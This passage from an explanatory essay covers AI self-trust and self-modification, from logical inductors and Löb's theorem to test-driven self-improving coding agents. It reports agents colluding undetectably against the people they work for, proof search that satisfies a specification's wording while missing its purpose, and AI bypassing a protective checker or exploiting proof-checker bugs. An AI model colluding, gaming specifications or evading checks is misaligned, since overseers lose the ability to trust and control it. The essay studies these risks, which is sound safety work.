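The gradual measure Wₙ allows a sensible exception to self-trust. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If its later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later opinion, and it doesn't. The self-trust theorem would be false if a sharp cutoff replaced Wₙ. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes this as giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. The inductor gives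 the sentence a very low probability if it supposes that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 if it supposes that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

This is good evidence for the adviser who thought that probabilistic reasoners could trust themselves, but it has two limits. The first is that the guarantees concern the long run. If every probability were set to zero on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. An adviser who reviewed one of MIRI's earlier papers on logical uncertainty had already complained about results of this type, and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now.

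The theorem also covers only later days of the same computation. A successor with new code is a different program, so an inductor would have to learn from experience how reliable the successor is, much as Christiano proposed. An inductor only assigns probabilities, and somebody would still have to specify how an agent should act on them.

### Copies, notebooks and self-destruction

Model polymorphism dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the button, but the participants in MIRI's 2015 workshop still found it unsatisfying. Demski wrote up three more test cases from their discussions, without claiming credit for them.

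In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that takes a lot of computing. It sees a copy of itself in the same situation that has already worked out the answer and taken action *a*. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it should be able to save time by taking *a* too. With model polymorphism it can't, because it trusts copies about future decisions but not about the one it has to make now.

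A commenter thought agents should not copy in this way. Suppose a perfect predictor tells an agent that the agent is about to take action a. The agent infers that a must be safe and takes it, although a could be any action and nobody has checked that it is safe. Demski then added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or that any chain of copying must start with an agent that did.

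In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem X, runs short of memory and writes X in a notebook. When it needs X again a week later, it can conclude from the entry that it once proved X, but Löb's theorem stops it from concluding X. Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "X is provable" as it would act on X. This handles the notebook problem but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle.

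The third case is called the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe tomorrow. Agents that use an endless sequence of systems avoid this, but have the drawback of rewriting themselves each time. Model polymorphism lets an agent avoid it without changing its code. Yudkowsky argued that this passed the test only technically, since the agent trusts its later self only because it comes later.

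The notebook is much less of a problem for an agent that uses probabilities, because the agent can treat the entry as strong evidence for X. It also has no reason to destroy itself merely because it lacks a proof, since it can compare the risks of stopping and continuing. But imitation remains risky, because every member of a group may take the others' choices as evidence that somebody has checked when nobody has. Demski's condition, that the chain must start with an agent that did the work, would be useful there too.

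Doubts about successors could also affect whether an agent improves itself at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the standard assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. An agent that can't tell whether an improved version would keep its goals has a reason not to make the improvement, whether it relies on proofs or on forecasts.

### Agents that predict or read each other

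Recent work supports Soares's claim that self-reference causes trouble outside logic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict a world containing other agents like themselves. To predict such a world well, an agent has to include that world among its hypotheses. Its predictions then depend on what the others will do, which depends on their predictions, which depend on what the first agent will do.

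The paper handles this circularity with an oracle, an idealised source of partly random answers that the agents can consult. The oracle's answers have to be consistent with a world in which agents use them, and it isn't obvious that such an oracle exists. Soares's 2016 comments mention an earlier result of this kind, in which MIRI used "reflective oracles" to answer a similar question in game theory. So prediction has its own problem of self-reference, but it seems solvable, at least for agents with an idealised oracle.

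More trust between agents isn't always good for people. FairBot cooperates with its copy because each can reason about the other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, warns that AI agents with this ability could also collude against the people they work for, in ways that people can neither match nor detect. It describes research by Oesterheld and Conitzer on how those people might change their agents' available actions and incentives in advance so that none of the people ends up worse off, without predicting how the agents will play. This is close to the Vingean principle, applied to agents that several people have sent to deal with each other.

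### From proofs to tests

The designers of today's self-modifying programs have mostly dropped proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof for every rewrite, including rewrites of the part that searches for proofs. Each rewrite would then be globally optimal, as far as the machine's formal system could establish. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber was not worried by Gödel's limits, since people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. His argument doesn't cover the Löbian obstacle, where the designers can see what the machine can't prove.

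Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the language model was trained. Their system starts with one coding agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

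1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Every agent has some chance.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten and continuing to larger sets if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

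After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample of SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so these gains came from better tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues had not used during the search. With that model, the first agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%.

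The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof that such a step would eventually lead to improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine could try it without one because a mistake did little harm: the agents ran in a sandbox with time limits, and the older versions stayed in the archive. Tests work well when one can undo a bad change, but MIRI was worried about agents that might make a dangerous, irreversible one.

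Test results are also weak evidence about properties that nobody tests. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make misalignment worse with each generation. They also assumed that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that gives more weight to how an agent's whole line of descendants performs. A parent agent in MIRI's work had to prove that its successors would do well, whereas this system measures how well they do.

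Like Milawa, the Darwin system has a part it can't rewrite, which maintains the archive and chooses the parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting the system also modify the procedure that proposes and applies modifications. When a system can change more of itself, its designers can rely less on a fixed part to catch mistakes.

### When proofs are cheap

When MIRI began this work, long formal proofs took experts years, but AI systems can now write them. In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A suggester that finds difficult proofs, an idealisation in 2014, is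 now a realistic component.

The drawback of demanding a proof for each action was that someone had to find all those proofs. If a language model can find them in minutes, the policy becomes more practical, and designers could put a permanent checker between an AI and its actions while letting the AI's other parts change freely. The checker would be insufficient only if the AI tried to build something that would act without going through it, because approving that would require trusting proofs that don't exist yet.

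Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist, so it applies however easy proofs are to find. Even a component that instantly suggests every proof in a consistent system T can't find a proof of "if T proves that a is good enough, then a is good enough" unless T already proves that a is good enough. Designers must also still assume at the start that T's theorems are true, however fast the search is.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to write the formal statement to be proved. To prove that a new testing tool will help, one would need a formal description of how a trained language model will respond to it, and nobody has one. Where a formal statement does exist, a powerful search may find a proof that satisfies the statement's wording but misses its purpose, as Claude did in the early version of Coquand's project. It may also find bugs in the proof checker, as people using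 AI models did with Lean's kernel in 2026.

Agents can still use proof for some questions and testing for others. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and be able to halt it. Tests are the way to find out whether a new tool makes the system a better programmer. But the claim that no update can alter or bypass the protected part is about code, and an AI could try to prove it before each update.
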